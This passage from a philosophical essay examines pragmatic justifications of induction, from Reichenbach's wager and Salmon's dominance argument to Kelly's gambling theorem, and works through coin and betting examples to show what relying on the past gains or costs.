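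As Briesen points out in *In Defence of Science*, the table leaves out a third option, which is to suspend judgment. If the aim is to gain true beliefs and avoid false ones, and nothing is predictable, then someone who makes no predictions does better than someone who makes bad ones. Relying on the past therefore no longer dominates every alternative. Briesen replies that people have to make predictions to survive, but concedes that this is a practical reason, which the aim of believing truths doesn't supply. I think the reply is good enough for decisions like whether to eat bread, since a hungry person who refuses to predict still has to eat something or go without.

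### Reichenbach's wager

According to Shaffer, the German philosopher Reichenbach first thought that induction rests on a principle we can know without experience, but later rejected this view. By the time he published *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he accepted Hume's argument that neither logic nor experience can show that inductive conclusions are true.

In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, an extract from that book, Reichenbach argues that Hume demanded too much by assuming that justifying an inference requires showing that its conclusion is true. Reichenbach holds that showing this is sufficient but not necessary. He gives the example of a man with a grave disease whose physician doesn't know whether an operation will save him, but says that "if there is any remedy, it is an operation". It makes sense to operate, even though nobody knows that the operation will work.

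In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach presents the result of an induction as a wager. He calls it a "posit", a statement that a person treats as true in deciding what to do, without claiming that it is true. In a 1932 paper that Shaffer quotes, he compares making a posit to backing the horse one believes to be fastest. Gamblers usually have some idea of the odds, but a person who posits that an observed frequency will persist has none, so Reichenbach calls this a blind posit. After making it, the person can use the frequency to give odds for particular events, and posits about those events are not blind. But the odds are only as good as the blind posit they depend on, so he concludes that our knowledge as a whole is a blind posit.

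If we can't give odds that induction will succeed, we need some other reason to bet on it. Reichenbach's reason is that induction will succeed if success is possible at all. *Going For Broke* (2010) classes this as a desperation argument and holds that it meets only some of the conditions under which such arguments are strong.

### The proof that the straight rule reaches the limit

Reichenbach wants to prove that induction will succeed if success is possible, so he has to define success. He considers "foreseeing the future" too vague, and replaces it with finding series of events whose frequency approaches a limit. He chooses this aim because he defines probability as the limit of a frequency. He regards this aim as broader than Hume's, since an exceptionless law, such as that bread always nourishes, is the special case in which the limit is 1. He calls a world "predictable" if it is orderly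 enough for us to construct series with limits, and admits that we don't know whether our world is predictable.

Briesen illustrates the idea with a poisonous mushroom. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 people known to have eaten a death cap died. The straight rule takes the observed frequency, 0.8, as the estimate of the long-run frequency. After *n* cases, call the observed frequency *f*ₙ. To say that *f*ₙ has the limit *p* means that for any margin, however small, there is some number of cases *N* after which *f*ₙ stays within that margin of *p* for good. The proof is then very short:

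1. Suppose the frequency has a limit *p*, and choose any margin of error.
2. By the definition of a limit, there is an *N* after which *f*ₙ always stays within that margin of *p*.
3. The straight rule's estimate after *n* cases is *f*ₙ.
4. So after *N* cases, every estimate the rule gives is within the chosen margin of *p*.

The straight rule finds the limit whenever there is one, and no method can find a limit that doesn't exist. Kading (1960) reports in *Concerning Mr. Feigl's “Vindication” of Induction* that Herbert Feigl, who defended the same kind of vindication, called it "trivial", although both Feigl and Reichenbach attached considerable importance to it.

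The proof doesn't establish how large *N* is. Suppose a coin lands tails a thousand times and then lands heads forever. The limiting frequency of heads is 1, but the straight rule puts it at 0 for the first thousand tosses and doesn't come within 0.01 of the truth until toss 100,000. A person who has seen only the thousand tails can't tell that the coin will land heads from then on. Reichenbach responded by introducing a "practical limit", one that a series reaches within a number of observations people can make. This is more useful, but it requires a more orderly world than the original condition does.

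Max Black objected that the straight rule improves its estimates only in the sense that it changes them as evidence comes in, and that a counter-inductive rule does so too. Salmon replies that the two rules differ in an important way. If the death rate from death caps has the limit 0.8, the straight rule's estimates must eventually stay close to 0.8. A rule that subtracts the observed frequency from 1 will settle near 0.2, and it will keep missing unless the limit is one half. (Such a rule can also give frequencies that add up to more than 1. If each face of a die has come up a sixth of the time, it gives every face a long-run frequency of 5/6.) Salmon is right about this, but his reply puts no limit on how long the straight rule's estimates may take to get close.

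The surgeon example suggests a stronger conclusion than the proof supports. The physician says that *only* an operation could work, so having one is necessary for recovery. Using the straight rule isn't necessary for finding a limit because, as Reichenbach recognised, other rules also converge on it. He therefore says that the *applicability* of the inductive principle is a necessary condition of there being a limit, meaning that the rule would find any limit that exists. A closer medical parallel would be a drug that is certain to cure the patient if anything can, though other drugs might also cure them.

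According to Salmon, Black made a related mistake. He thought Reichenbach's side claimed that only induction can predict successfully, and objected that some other method might do so. But Reichenbach claimed only that induction can succeed if any other method can, so the objection does not refute him. To refute him, a critic would have to describe a world in which another method succeeds and induction fails. Later critics tried to do this, usually by imagining a reliable clairvoyant.

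### Salmon's matrix and Shaffer's reconstruction

Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, restates Reichenbach's argument as a comparison between induction and crystal gazing. Nature may or may not be uniform. If it is, induction works, and crystal gazing may or may not work. If it isn't, induction fails, and so does crystal gazing. The case for dominance is easiest to see if we divide the first possibility in two:

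| | Nature uniform, gazing works | Nature uniform, gazing fails | Nature not uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Crystal gazing | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |

Induction never does worse than crystal gazing and does better in the middle column, so we have, in Salmon's words, "everything to gain and nothing to lose". The least obvious entry is the failure of crystal gazing in the last column. Salmon explains that if the crystal gazer were consistently right, this would itself be a uniformity, and we could learn of it by induction.

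In 1957, Salmon had put the same idea in terms of sets. If one rule would produce true conclusions in every situation where any other available rule would, then that rule is at least as good as any of the others.

Salmon compares induction with each rival method, whereas the no-downside argument compares relying on the past with ignoring it. Reichenbach and Salmon try to show more, because they want induction to match even a rival that works. Someone who only wants to know whether to consult the past at all could accept a weaker conclusion.

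Salmon didn't think the argument succeeded as it stood. He complained that it specifies neither the inductive method nor what counts as success, and that uniformity comes in degrees. A precise version of the argument, however, justifies too many rules. He still considered it the most promising approach to Hume's problem, and in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction* (Salmon, 1991) he maintained that the programme could succeed with some additions.

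Shaffer tries to allow for degrees of uniformity. He imagines scoring every possible world from 0 to 1 for uniformity, with a threshold above which an inductive rule beats random selection. Scientific induction succeeds in a perfectly uniform world, does better than chance in worlds above the threshold, and fails, like every other method, in a world with no uniformity. Shaffer concludes that Reichenbach's claim still holds, namely that if any inductive method will succeed, scientific induction will.

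I don't think this follows, because Shaffer's premise is that induction succeeds *less* often than chance in worlds with some uniformity but less than the threshold. If so, a person in such a world would do better by choosing at random, and relying on the past has a downside. The premise also doesn't rule out that another method could beat chance there. A scale is more realistic than "uniform or not", but it includes these intermediate worlds, which the two-column table left out.

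*Grounding Reichenbach's Pragmatic Vindication of Induction* (Shaffer, 2017) formalises the argument using two rules of decision theory: dominance and the minimax principle, which recommends the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the coin table, the worst outcome is the same in both rows, so minimax alone doesn't favour either and the argument needs dominance. Minimax does favour relying on the past if we count a missed gain as a loss, because someone who ignores the record risks missing 30 percentage points of accuracy, while someone who follows it misses nothing in either column.

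Philosophers still defend arguments of this kind. Pitts (2023), in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*, traces one line of them from Feigl and Reichenbach through Salmon to Gerhard Schurz, who applies induction to the track records of prediction methods. Huegerich (2025), in the online draft *A pragmatic justification for predictive methods*, gives a pragmatic reason to expect a method to perform as well in the future as it has so far. He intends this reason not to depend on claims about how evidence confirms broader theories.

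### From limits to shared information

The no-downside argument replaces Reichenbach's condition, that a limit exists, with the condition that past and future share information. His proof does not carry over, because neither condition implies the other.

If someone knows that a coin is fair, its past tosses give them no information about future ones, because the tosses are independent. The frequency of heads will still almost certainly approach one half in the long run, and the straight rule will find this limit. Induction therefore succeeds by Reichenbach's standard but gains nothing by the standard of the no-downside argument.

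The past can carry information about the future even when the frequency of an outcome has no limit. Suppose a coin shows one side once, the other side twice, the first side four times, the other eight times and so on, with only the opening side random. The first toss then reveals every later toss, so it carries a full bit about the future. Yet the frequency of heads keeps swinging between about a third and about two thirds, because each new run is longer than all the earlier runs combined. The straight rule therefore never gives a stable estimate of that frequency, even though a person who knows the pattern can predict every toss after the first.

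Reichenbach could reply that we should count repeats, meaning tosses that match the one before, instead of heads. Nearly every toss of the doubling coin is a repeat, and the exceptions become rarer as the runs get longer, so the frequency of repeats has the limit 1. For the ordinary repeating coin with *r* = 0.8, the frequency of heads approaches one half, which is no help to a gambler, but the frequency of repeats approaches 0.8. Since Reichenbach aims to *find* series that have limits, he can say that a good inductive reasoner would look for these. The convergence proof, however, applies to a series that someone has already chosen, so it gives no reason to count repeats instead of heads.

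The reply also fails when information concerns a single occasion. A passenger can learn something about tomorrow's train from an announcement that the union has called a strike, even if the line will close for good the day after. There is then no endless series of trains, and so no limiting frequency, but the passenger still has something to gain by reading the news.

Black had a similar worry about Reichenbach's aim. He said that someone can consistently want to predict the future without caring about limits of frequencies, so Reichenbach had narrowed the aim of science instead of making it more precise. Salmon answers that Reichenbach argued at length that all problems of prediction reduce to finding limits, even those about single events, which he treated by referring them to infinite sequences. Salmon concedes that this argument may not be completely adequate. The passenger's case suggests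 that Black was right, since we can describe what the passenger learns, and why it is useful, without mentioning an infinite sequence.

With the new condition, both of the argument's conditional premises need new support. Reichenbach's proof concerns estimates that come right eventually, whereas the second premise is that relying on the past leads to better predictions, perhaps on the very next toss. The case where induction fails was easy for Reichenbach, since nobody can find a limit that doesn't exist. Under the new condition, it is the case where past and future are independent. The record then cannot help anyone predict, so a person loses nothing by *ignoring* it, but this doesn't establish the third premise, that they lose nothing by *using* it.

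### Does the table presuppose induction?

The first premise of the no-downside argument is true by logic alone, the next two describe only what would happen if the past and future did or did not share information, and the fourth is a principle of choice. The argument therefore doesn't assert that they do share information. The reasoning from these premises is deductive, so it doesn't use an inductive rule to defend induction. *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* (2017) likewise argues that we can justify induction deductively, relative to a particular end.

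But people usually fill in such a table from experience of the consequences of actions. The physician knows that only an operation could save the patient because of what happened to earlier patients. Reichenbach admits that the physician's reasoning presupposes inductions. He says that he uses the example only to show the structure of the argument, and that for induction itself a proof is possible that doesn't presuppose induction. His convergence proof meets this standard. It uses the definitions of a limit and of the straight rule, and it would be valid in a world without any regularities.

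Defenders of induction often say that we can test a rival such as clairvoyance by its record, but Black pointed out that a clairvoyant could equally well use clairvoyance to find out whether induction will go on working. Salmon agrees that this is possible but thinks it would be pointless, because it would use a method that has no justification to test one that has. This is a fair answer if the vindication works, but it cannot be part of the vindication, because it assumes that induction already has a justification that its rival lacks.

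A more serious difficulty is that finding the limit of a frequency doesn't keep anyone alive. Reichenbach says that we need induction in order to act. His example is a driver who turns the wheel to the right to go right, and he adds that our stake in the wager is life itself. Suppose the choice is between eating bread, because past loaves have nourished people, and drawing lots between bread and gravel. To show that eating bread is the better bet, we have to know that people will still need nourishment tomorrow, and that bread is no more dangerous than gravel if the past is no guide. Hume argued that we can't know such things without relying on experience.

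One could reply that if the past is no guide, we have no reason to expect more harm from bread than from gravel, so the risks cancel out. This is plausible, but it is a different argument. It relies on the principle of indifference, which supported both Laplace's prior and the even prior, and its conclusion is only that the two options are equally good *on average*. Weak dominance requires the first option to be no worse in every possible state, and it is worse if bread has become poisonous and gravel has not.

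The defender can avoid all this by measuring success with a score, such as one point for each correct prediction. Whoever sets up the comparison decides what earns a point, so they can fill in the table using only mathematics, as in the coin example. But the argument then shows only that relying on the past is a good way to earn points. Most people want correct predictions because they expect them to be useful, and that expectation comes from experience. So I think the argument is circular as a claim about how to live, which is what Reichenbach wanted, though not as a claim about prediction.

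Even the narrower argument could be informative only to people who regard shared information as possible but decline to give it a probability. Someone who gives a probability of one in a hundred to the coin with *r* = 0.8, and otherwise expects *r* = 0.5, gives the next toss a probability of 0.503 of repeating the last one. For them, past and future already share a little information. Giving the redundancy assumption a positive probability therefore amounts to having a prior that learns from experience, and a person with such a prior already has reason to follow the record without the table.

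## What does the bet pay if past and future do share information?

The second premise of the no-downside argument is that relying on the past leads to better predictions if past and future share information. Reichenbach's proof doesn't give this premise the support it needs. A theorem about gambling provides some support and also quantifies the gain.

### Kelly's gambler

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagines a gambler with a private wire that brings the results of baseball games while bookmakers are still taking bets. The teams are equally matched, so a winning bet returns twice the stake. If the results are always correct, the gambler can stake everything on every game and double their wealth each time.

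Now suppose the wire is right only 80% of the time. Staking everything still maximises the gambler's *expected* wealth, which grows by 60% a game and after twenty games is about 12,000 times what they started with. But this average comes entirely from a 1 in 87 chance of winning all twenty games and multiplying their wealth by a million, because a single loss leaves them broke.

So Kelly's gambler instead maximises the average logarithm of the factor by which each bet multiplies their wealth. In base 2, this average is a growth rate in bits, and 1 bit a round means that wealth doubles every round. Kelly chose the logarithm because the logarithms of successive factors add up, and over many bets their average approaches its expected value. He stresses that the choice has nothing to do with how much the gambler values money.

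Let *x* be the outcome and *y* what the gambler knows before betting. The odds are fair, meaning that a unit staked on *x* returns 1/P(*x*) if *x* happens. After learning *y*, the gambler divides their whole wealth among the possible outcomes and puts a share *b*(*x*|*y*) on each. If *x* happens, their wealth multiplies by *b*(*x*|*y*) ÷ P(*x*), which we can split into two factors:

[P(*x*|*y*) ÷ P(*x*)] × [*b*(*x*|*y*) ÷ P(*x*|*y*)].

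The average logarithm of the left-hand factor is the mutual information between *x* and *y*. The average logarithm of the other is never positive, and it is zero only if the gambler's shares equal the true conditional probabilities. So

growth rate = I(*x*; *y*) − D,

where D is the average of log₂ [P(*x*|*y*) ÷ *b*(*x*|*y*)] and measures how far the shares are from the true probabilities. The best the gambler can do is to make D zero by dividing the stake in proportion to those probabilities, and their wealth then grows at a rate equal to the mutual information. Without the wire, the best possible growth rate at fair odds is zero. The information therefore raises the growth rate by exactly I(*x*; *y*).

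Kelly shows that the increase is the same even if the posted odds differ from the true ones, as long as the bookmaker takes no cut. The gambler still ignores the posted odds and divides the stake among the outcomes in proportion to their true conditional probabilities.

### Betting on the repeating coin

Someone who bets on the repeating coin has no private wire, but can use the record of past tosses instead. Kelly considered only independent outcomes. *On Directed Information and Gambling* (Permuter, Kim and Weissman, 2008) extends Kelly's result to outcomes that depend on earlier ones. Its example is a two-horse race in which the last winner wins again with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.8, the race is equivalent to the repeating coin with *r* = 0.8.

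At even odds, the best bet puts 80% of the gambler's wealth on a repeat of the last result and 20% on a switch. A repeat multiplies their wealth by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and a switch by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The growth rate is

0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278 bits a round.

This is the mutual information between adjacent tosses, and it means that wealth grows by about 21% a round. Eight repeats and two switches, for example, turn 1 unit into 6.9. A person who ignores the record and puts half on each side still has 1 unit. (If *r* is really 0.5, the 80–20 split loses money.)

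Individual results vary widely. Each toss has a one in five chance of costing the gambler 60% of their wealth. The chance that they have less than they started with is about 12% after ten bets and below one in a thousand after a hundred. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) points out that such a gambler can lose money on any single race but can never go bust, because they bet something on every outcome they consider possible.

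Suppose the bookmaker also uses the record, setting odds from the last toss so that a one-unit bet returns 1.25 units on a repeat and 5 on a switch. The 80–20 bettor then breaks even on every toss, while someone who keeps putting half on each side loses about 18% a round, or 0.278 bits. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) explains this with a formula in which the growth rate is the distance of the bookmaker's probabilities from the true ones, minus the distance of the gambler's. The bookmaker's knowledge therefore affects whether anyone makes money, but not the advantage of using the record over ignoring it.

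### Bits and correct predictions

Someone who only wants to call the coin correctly improves from 50% to 80% by following the last result. Kelly describes a gambler for whom accuracy is the better measure, because the gambler's wife allows them to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest the winnings. This gambler should put the whole dollar on the most promising outcome, and with the repeating coin they would win 60 cents a week on average.

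However, shared information doesn't always increase the number of correct predictions. The train in the earlier example always runs except on strike days, one day in ten, when it runs half the time. A passenger who always predicts that it will run is right 95% of the time. Checking the news for strikes doesn't improve this, because on strike days either prediction has an even chance of being right. Yet the news carries 0.19 bits of information about whether the train will run, which a gambler could use to increase their wealth by 14% a day at fair odds.

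| | Repeating coin: ignoring the last toss | Repeating coin: using it | Train: ignoring the news | Train: using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 50% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Average squared penalty | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.048 | 0.025 |
| Growth at fair odds | 0 | 21% | 0 | 14% |

The second premise is therefore false if "better predictions" means more correct ones. It is easier to defend if predictions are probabilities and the score rewards accurate probabilities, as the squared penalty and Kelly's growth rate do.

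Even a gambler can have information that is worth nothing to them. A coin with *r* = 0.51 satisfies the redundancy assumption, but adjacent tosses share only about 0.0003 bits. If the bookmaker returns 1.95 for a winning unit instead of 2, a unit bet on a repeat returns 0.51 × 1.95 = 0.995 on average. Under Kelly's rule for bookmakers who take a cut, the gambler then places no bet and so does no better than someone who has never seen the record.

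### Finding the right probabilities

So far, the gambler has known the true conditional probabilities. Kemp and Bettencourt (2022), in *The Bayesian Origins of Growth Rates in Stochastic Environments*, study a gambler who doesn't know them. D in the formula above is then greater than zero, and the gambler's growth rate is the mutual information minus D.

Suppose *r* is 0.8, but the gambler thinks it is 0.6. They bet too cautiously, and their wealth grows by 11% a round instead of the 21% they would earn with the right estimate. A gambler who thinks *r* is 0.9 bets too boldly and earns 16%. One who thinks it is about 0.96 breaks even, and one who thinks it is 0.99 loses 21% a round, because each switch leaves them with a fiftieth of their wealth. All these gamblers expect a repeat every time, and they are right equally often. Overconfidence alone can turn the gain into a loss, even though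 the past is informative and the gambler has correctly identified the pattern.

A gambler who doesn't know *r* can estimate it from the record, for example by applying Laplace's rule for the urn to repeats instead of white balls. The gambler starts by betting evenly, which gains nothing, and bets more on another repeat as repeats accumulate. The table compares this gambler with one who knows from the start that *r* is 0.8, when both begin with 1 unit.

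| | Wealth of a gambler who knows *r* | Wealth of a gambler who learns it |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 bets (8 repeats) | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| After 100 bets (80 repeats) | 235 million | 23 million |

After a hundred bets, learning has cost this gambler about nine tenths of the fortune they could have had. In bits, the cost is 1.7 after ten bets and 3.3 after a hundred. It keeps growing, but only as fast as ½ log₂ *n*, where *n* is the number of bets, so the cost per bet shrinks towards zero and the gambler's growth rate approaches 0.278 bits per bet.

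Kemp and Bettencourt likewise conclude that Bayesian learning raises the growth rate to the mutual information in the long run. They assume a stationary environment, and the learner in the table also assumes that only the last toss matters. Both assumptions concern which pattern to look for, and neither follows from the redundancy assumption. If *r* changed every few tosses, an estimate based on the whole record could be badly wrong even if each toss carried a lot of information about the next.

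### Information out of reach

Sometimes the past contains all the information needed to predict the future, but nobody can extract it. Suppose a casino replaces the coin with a program that generates pseudorandom numbers. The casino picks a secret starting number, or seed, by tossing a fair coin 256 times, and the program calculates a million heads and tails from the seed. The gambler has a copy of the program but doesn't know the seed.

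After somewhat more than 256 results, almost certainly only one seed fits the record. That seed determines every later result, so the record carries a full bit about the next one, and a gambler who knew the conditional probabilities could double their wealth each time. But to know them, the gambler would have to find the seed among about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. For a well-designed generator, no practical shortcut is publicly known, although nobody has proved that none exists. To anyone with a realistic amount of computing power, the results look like tosses of a fair coin.

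This is possible because mutual information doesn't take into account how hard the probabilities are to calculate.

More computing power would not remove every obstacle. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents a simplified version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument, which shows that every computable prediction method fails on some computable sequence. One can build a sequence that defeats a given method by calculating the probabilities the method gives for the next result, choosing a result to which it gives a probability of at most one half, and repeating. A gambler who divides their stake according to the method's probabilities would then never make a profit on a single toss at even odds. Yet the sequence follows a definite rule, so a different method that used this rule would predict it perfectly.

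The "pays if true" cell of the no-downside table therefore contains a possible gain, and how much of it a person gets depends on their method, their computing power and how they score predictions. This need not defeat the argument, since weak dominance requires a gain in only one possible state. A person who can't extract the information and gives each result a probability of one half does as well as someone who ignores the past. The overconfident gambler is more of a problem, because they rely on an informative past and still end up worse off than if they had ignored it. A defender of the argument has to say which method of relying on the past it is meant to justify.

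### The short run

Even if a series has a limit, the straight rule can still fail for a finite stretch of any length, as it does when a coin lands tails a thousand times before it turns to heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces an objection based on this to Salmon and Laurence BonJour. People only act in finite time, but Reichenbach's vindication places essentially no constraint on what a person may expect in the short run, where people use induction and most need a justification for it.

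Suppose someone estimates the death rate from death caps as zero until a million people have eaten them, and then follows the straight rule. Their estimate converges on the true rate as surely as the straight rule's does, so the convergence proof supports both rules equally. Reichenbach thought that the straight rule carries the smallest risk, but that the choice between such rules "is not of a great relevance", since they all lead to the same limit if people follow them for long enough. I don't think this is an adequate answer, because someone deciding whether to eat a death cap can't use an estimate that will be right only after a million people have eaten them.

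The same problem affects convergence theorems that use priors. In *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*, Earman and Salmon consider a person who gives some positive probability to a generalisation such as "this coin always lands heads". If the coin keeps landing heads, the person's probability for heads on the next toss must approach 1, but Earman and Salmon point out that this result gives no information about how quickly. For example, suppose the person gives the generalisation a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ and otherwise expects a fair coin. After 50 heads in a row, they still consider the next toss almost exactly even, but after 110 they are more than 99.9% sure of heads.

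Kelly's approach is an improvement in one respect. The gain of 0.278 bits is an average per bet, so the expected gain begins with the first bet rather than in the limit. Permuter and colleagues prove that splitting the stake in proportion to the true conditional probabilities maximises expected growth over any finite number of rounds. But a person facing Hume's problem doesn't know the true probabilities, and an expected gain can still turn out to be a loss. Kelly concedes that if the game will stop after a certain number of bets, the best strategy depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune.

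It is also unclear why someone who will bet only once should care about an average. Salmon (1955), in *The short run*, discusses an example from the American philosopher Charles Peirce. A man must draw one card from one of two packs. One has twenty-five red cards and one black, and the other has twenty-five black and one red. A red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black one eternal misery. He should obviously choose the mostly red pack, but it is hard to explain why if probability is a frequency in a long series, as Reichenbach held, because the man will draw only once. People who treat probabilities as degrees of belief can explain the choice more easily, since they can assign a probability to a single draw, but they still have to justify their prior.

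A defender of induction can answer part of the short-run objection with rules that have finite-time guarantees. Sterkenburg describes one such method, which combines many predictors. On every finite sequence, its total penalty exceeds any one predictor's by at most an amount fixed in advance.

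## What does the bet cost if past and future share nothing?

In an independent world, the past carries no information about the future, so someone who relies on it has nothing to gain. The no-downside argument also requires that they have nothing to lose. This is true of someone who must call a fair coin and only wants to be right as often as possible. It is no longer true if they bet on their predictions, can decline to predict, or must spend resources keeping a record.

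### Calling a fair coin

The repeating coin with *r* = 0.5 is an ordinary fair coin. Suppose a person must call every toss and gets one point for each correct call. Whatever the record so far, the next toss is equally likely to land either way. If the record leads the person to call heads with probability *h*, their chance of being right is

½ × *h* + ½ × (1 − *h*) = ½.

Since *h* drops out, the result is the same whether the bettor calls whatever came up last, uses counter-induction, always calls heads or draws lots. These methods also have the same chance of any particular score. A fixed method produces a different sequence of right and wrong calls for each of the 1,024 possible histories of ten tosses, so every method has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right.

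Two methods can still score very differently in the same history. One person calls heads first and then always calls the last result, while another calls heads every time. If the coin lands heads five times and then tails five times, the first person gets nine right and the second gets five. If it alternates, starting with heads, the first gets one right and the second gets five. Both methods have the same total score over all 1,024 possible histories of ten tosses, so neither can do better in some histories without doing worse in others. If each history counts as a state of the world, neither method weakly dominates the other. The claim that relying on the past does not lower the score is therefore a claim about the average over all histories.

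It also depends on the coin being fair. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the observer knows this. Past and future tosses share no information. Always calling heads is right 70% of the time, while calling the last result is right only when two successive tosses agree, which happens 58% of the time. A defender could rightly answer that a sensible person who knows the bias wouldn't let the last toss overrule it, but such a person makes the same calls as someone who never looks at the record.

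### Betting with false confidence

Consider again the gambler who bets at even odds, with 80% of their wealth on a repeat and 20% on a switch. If *r* is really 0.5, the factors of 1.6 for a repeat and 0.4 for a switch are equally likely, and the growth rate is

0.5 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.339 − 0.661 = −0.322 bits a round.

This is a loss of 20% a round. After ten rounds with five repeats, the gambler has 1.6⁵ × 0.4⁵ = 0.107, or about 11%, of the starting money. Someone who put half on each side would still have all of it.

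With no mutual information, only the penalty D is left in Kelly's formula. D is known as the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the gambler's, and here it is

0.5 × log₂ (0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log₂ (0.5/0.2) = 0.322 bits.

Relative entropy is also the average number of extra bits the wrong code uses. An ideal code for a coin that repeats 80% of the time uses 0.322 bits for each repeat and 2.322 bits for each switch. If the coin is fair, this code uses 1.322 bits a toss on average, while writing down heads or tails takes 1 bit. The relative entropy is the difference, 0.322 bits a toss.

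D is never negative, so a bettor who splits all their wealth between heads and tails on a fair coin at even odds cannot have a positive growth rate. If they vary the split based on past tosses, their growth rate is negative.

Whether this counts as a cost depends on the score:

| Fair coin | Ignoring the record | Expecting a repeat with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calls | 50% | 50% |
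| Average wealth after ten bets | 1 | 1 |
| Average squared penalty | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Growth at even odds | 0 | −20% a round |

The *average* wealth stays at 1 because the gains of a few lucky gamblers offset the losses of most. Ten repeats in a row, a 1 in 1,024 chance, multiply a gambler's wealth by 110, but about 83% of gamblers have less after ten bets than they started with. The bet costs nothing to someone who cares only about the average, as long as the bookmaker takes no cut.

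A defender who counts correct calls can say that relying on the past does no harm when the coin is fair, but can't count the benefit of news about a train strike, which improves a passenger's probabilities without making their predictions right more often. The squared penalty counts both that benefit and the harm from false confidence. For the repeating coin, the two are equal. Compared with a forecast of 0.5, expecting a repeat with probability 0.8 lowers the average penalty by 0.09 if that is the true probability, and raises it by 0.09 if the coin is fair.

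A less confident gambler loses much less. If the coin is fair and fifty of a hundred tosses are repeats, a gambler who estimates the chance of a repeat by Laplace's rule turns 1 unit into 0.12, while one who keeps to the 80–20 split ends with about a five-billionth of a unit. Learning from the record is therefore far safer than assuming a pattern, but the gambler here still loses most of the stake. A gambler can limit the loss further by using the record to bet part of the stake and ignoring it for the rest.

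### Declining to predict

Everyone so far has had to make a prediction, but the fisherman in Reichenbach's best-known illustration doesn't have to. He wants to fish in an unexplored part of the sea, and nobody can tell him whether it contains any fish. Reichenbach advises him to cast his net, since trying is better than being certain to catch nothing. The philosopher Marc Lange, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that this "presumes that there is no cost to trying".

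If casting the net costs something, neither option weakly dominates the other, because the fisherman does better to cast if there are fish and to stay at home if there are none. If a cast costs 1 unit and a catch is worth 10, he should cast when he thinks the chance of a catch is more than one in ten. But Reichenbach holds that we don't know the inductive wager's chance of success, so on his account nobody can do this calculation for induction as a whole.

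The same problem arises with the coin if players may pass. Suppose a correct call earns 1 point, a wrong call loses *c* points, and passing earns 0. A player with probability *a* of being right gains by calling only if

*a* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

When *c* is 1, a player needs to be right more than half the time to gain, so calling a fair coin is neither better nor worse than passing. When *c* is 2, calling a fair coin (*r* = 0.5) loses an average of 0.5 points a toss, while following the last result gains 0.4 if *r* is 0.8. Following the last result therefore beats passing only if the player gives the informative coin a probability of more than 5/9. When players had to call every toss, any probability above zero was enough to favour following the last result.

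A player could pass for the first hundred tosses and start calling only if at least 65 of them were repeats. A fair coin produces that many repeats less than 0.2% of the time, and a coin with *r* = 0.8 almost always does. This rule makes the expected loss very small. However, it works only if *r* stays the same after the hundredth toss, and the player has to count a hundred tosses before earning anything.

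### What failure would cost

Reichenbach describes the consequences of failure in two ways that are hard to reconcile. If induction doesn't succeed, he writes, "our trial was in vain", which suggests that we lose only the effort. A page later, he says that our life is at stake. Someone who eats an unfamiliar mushroom because the last ten were harmless may lose much more than effort.

The high stakes support Reichenbach's argument only when not trying would be as bad as trying and failing. A starving fisherman should cast his net even if it may tear, and a patient who will certainly die without an operation has little reason to fear it. A patient who could live another ten years without the operation needs to know the odds that it will succeed. Eating bread is more like the first two cases, since a person who never eats will starve. Roulette is more like the third, since a person who doesn't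 bet keeps their money.

*Going For Broke* compares several desperate strategies of this kind. A hockey team that is one goal down near the end of a match may replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. The team is then more likely to concede another goal, but losing by two is no worse than losing by one. In some forms of bridge, missing the target by two tricks is worse than missing it by one, so a player still has a reason to be careful. *Going For Broke* holds that induction has no such degrees of defeat, so the usual reasons for caution don't apply to it.

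This is wrong for anyone who acts on probabilities. Two gamblers bet all their money on each toss of a fair coin, at even odds, splitting it between a repeat of the last result and a change. After ten tosses with five repeats, the gambler who put 80% on a repeat each time has 11% of their starting wealth, and the one who put 99% on it has about a ten-millionth. Both were wrong about the coin, but the more confident gambler ended up with far less.

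### Clifford and James on error

People can disagree about how bad it is to be wrong, even when no money is involved. The mathematician W. K. Clifford argued in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. His main example is a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship but reassures himself that it has come home safely from many voyages. He sends it out full of emigrants, and it sinks. Clifford holds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because his evidence gave him no right to his belief. The shipowner reasons inductively, but badly, partly because he relies on the ship's record and ignores the signs that it needs repair.

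The American philosopher William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that finding truth and avoiding error are separate aims, since a person can avoid every error by believing nothing. Evidence cannot decide how to balance the two. James compared a person who fears error above all to a general who tells soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

In numerical terms, this disagreement is about the size of the penalty *c*. Clifford would set it high. If *c* is 99, a person should express a belief only when it has more than a 99% chance of being true. James thinks nobody is obliged to set it so high. If *c* is ½, even a blind call on a fair coin gains a quarter of a point on average, so passing is the worse choice. When passing is an option, relying on the past in the fair-coin world loses points on average only if *c* is greater than 1. Mathematics doesn't determine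 which value to choose, so a person who cares more about avoiding error than about finding truth can reject the no-downside argument without making a mistake.

James's position gives the defender only limited help, because he defended believing without sufficient evidence only when the choice is unavoidable, something important depends on it and evidence can't settle it. On most scientific questions, he thought it better to wait, so he would hardly have urged anyone to form beliefs about a coin when they could decline to bet.

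Clifford was less strict about induction than his rule suggests. He allowed people to believe things beyond their experience by assuming that what they don't know is like what they do know. Hume argued that nobody has non-circular evidence for that assumption, so Clifford's rule seems to forbid it.

### The cost of keeping a record

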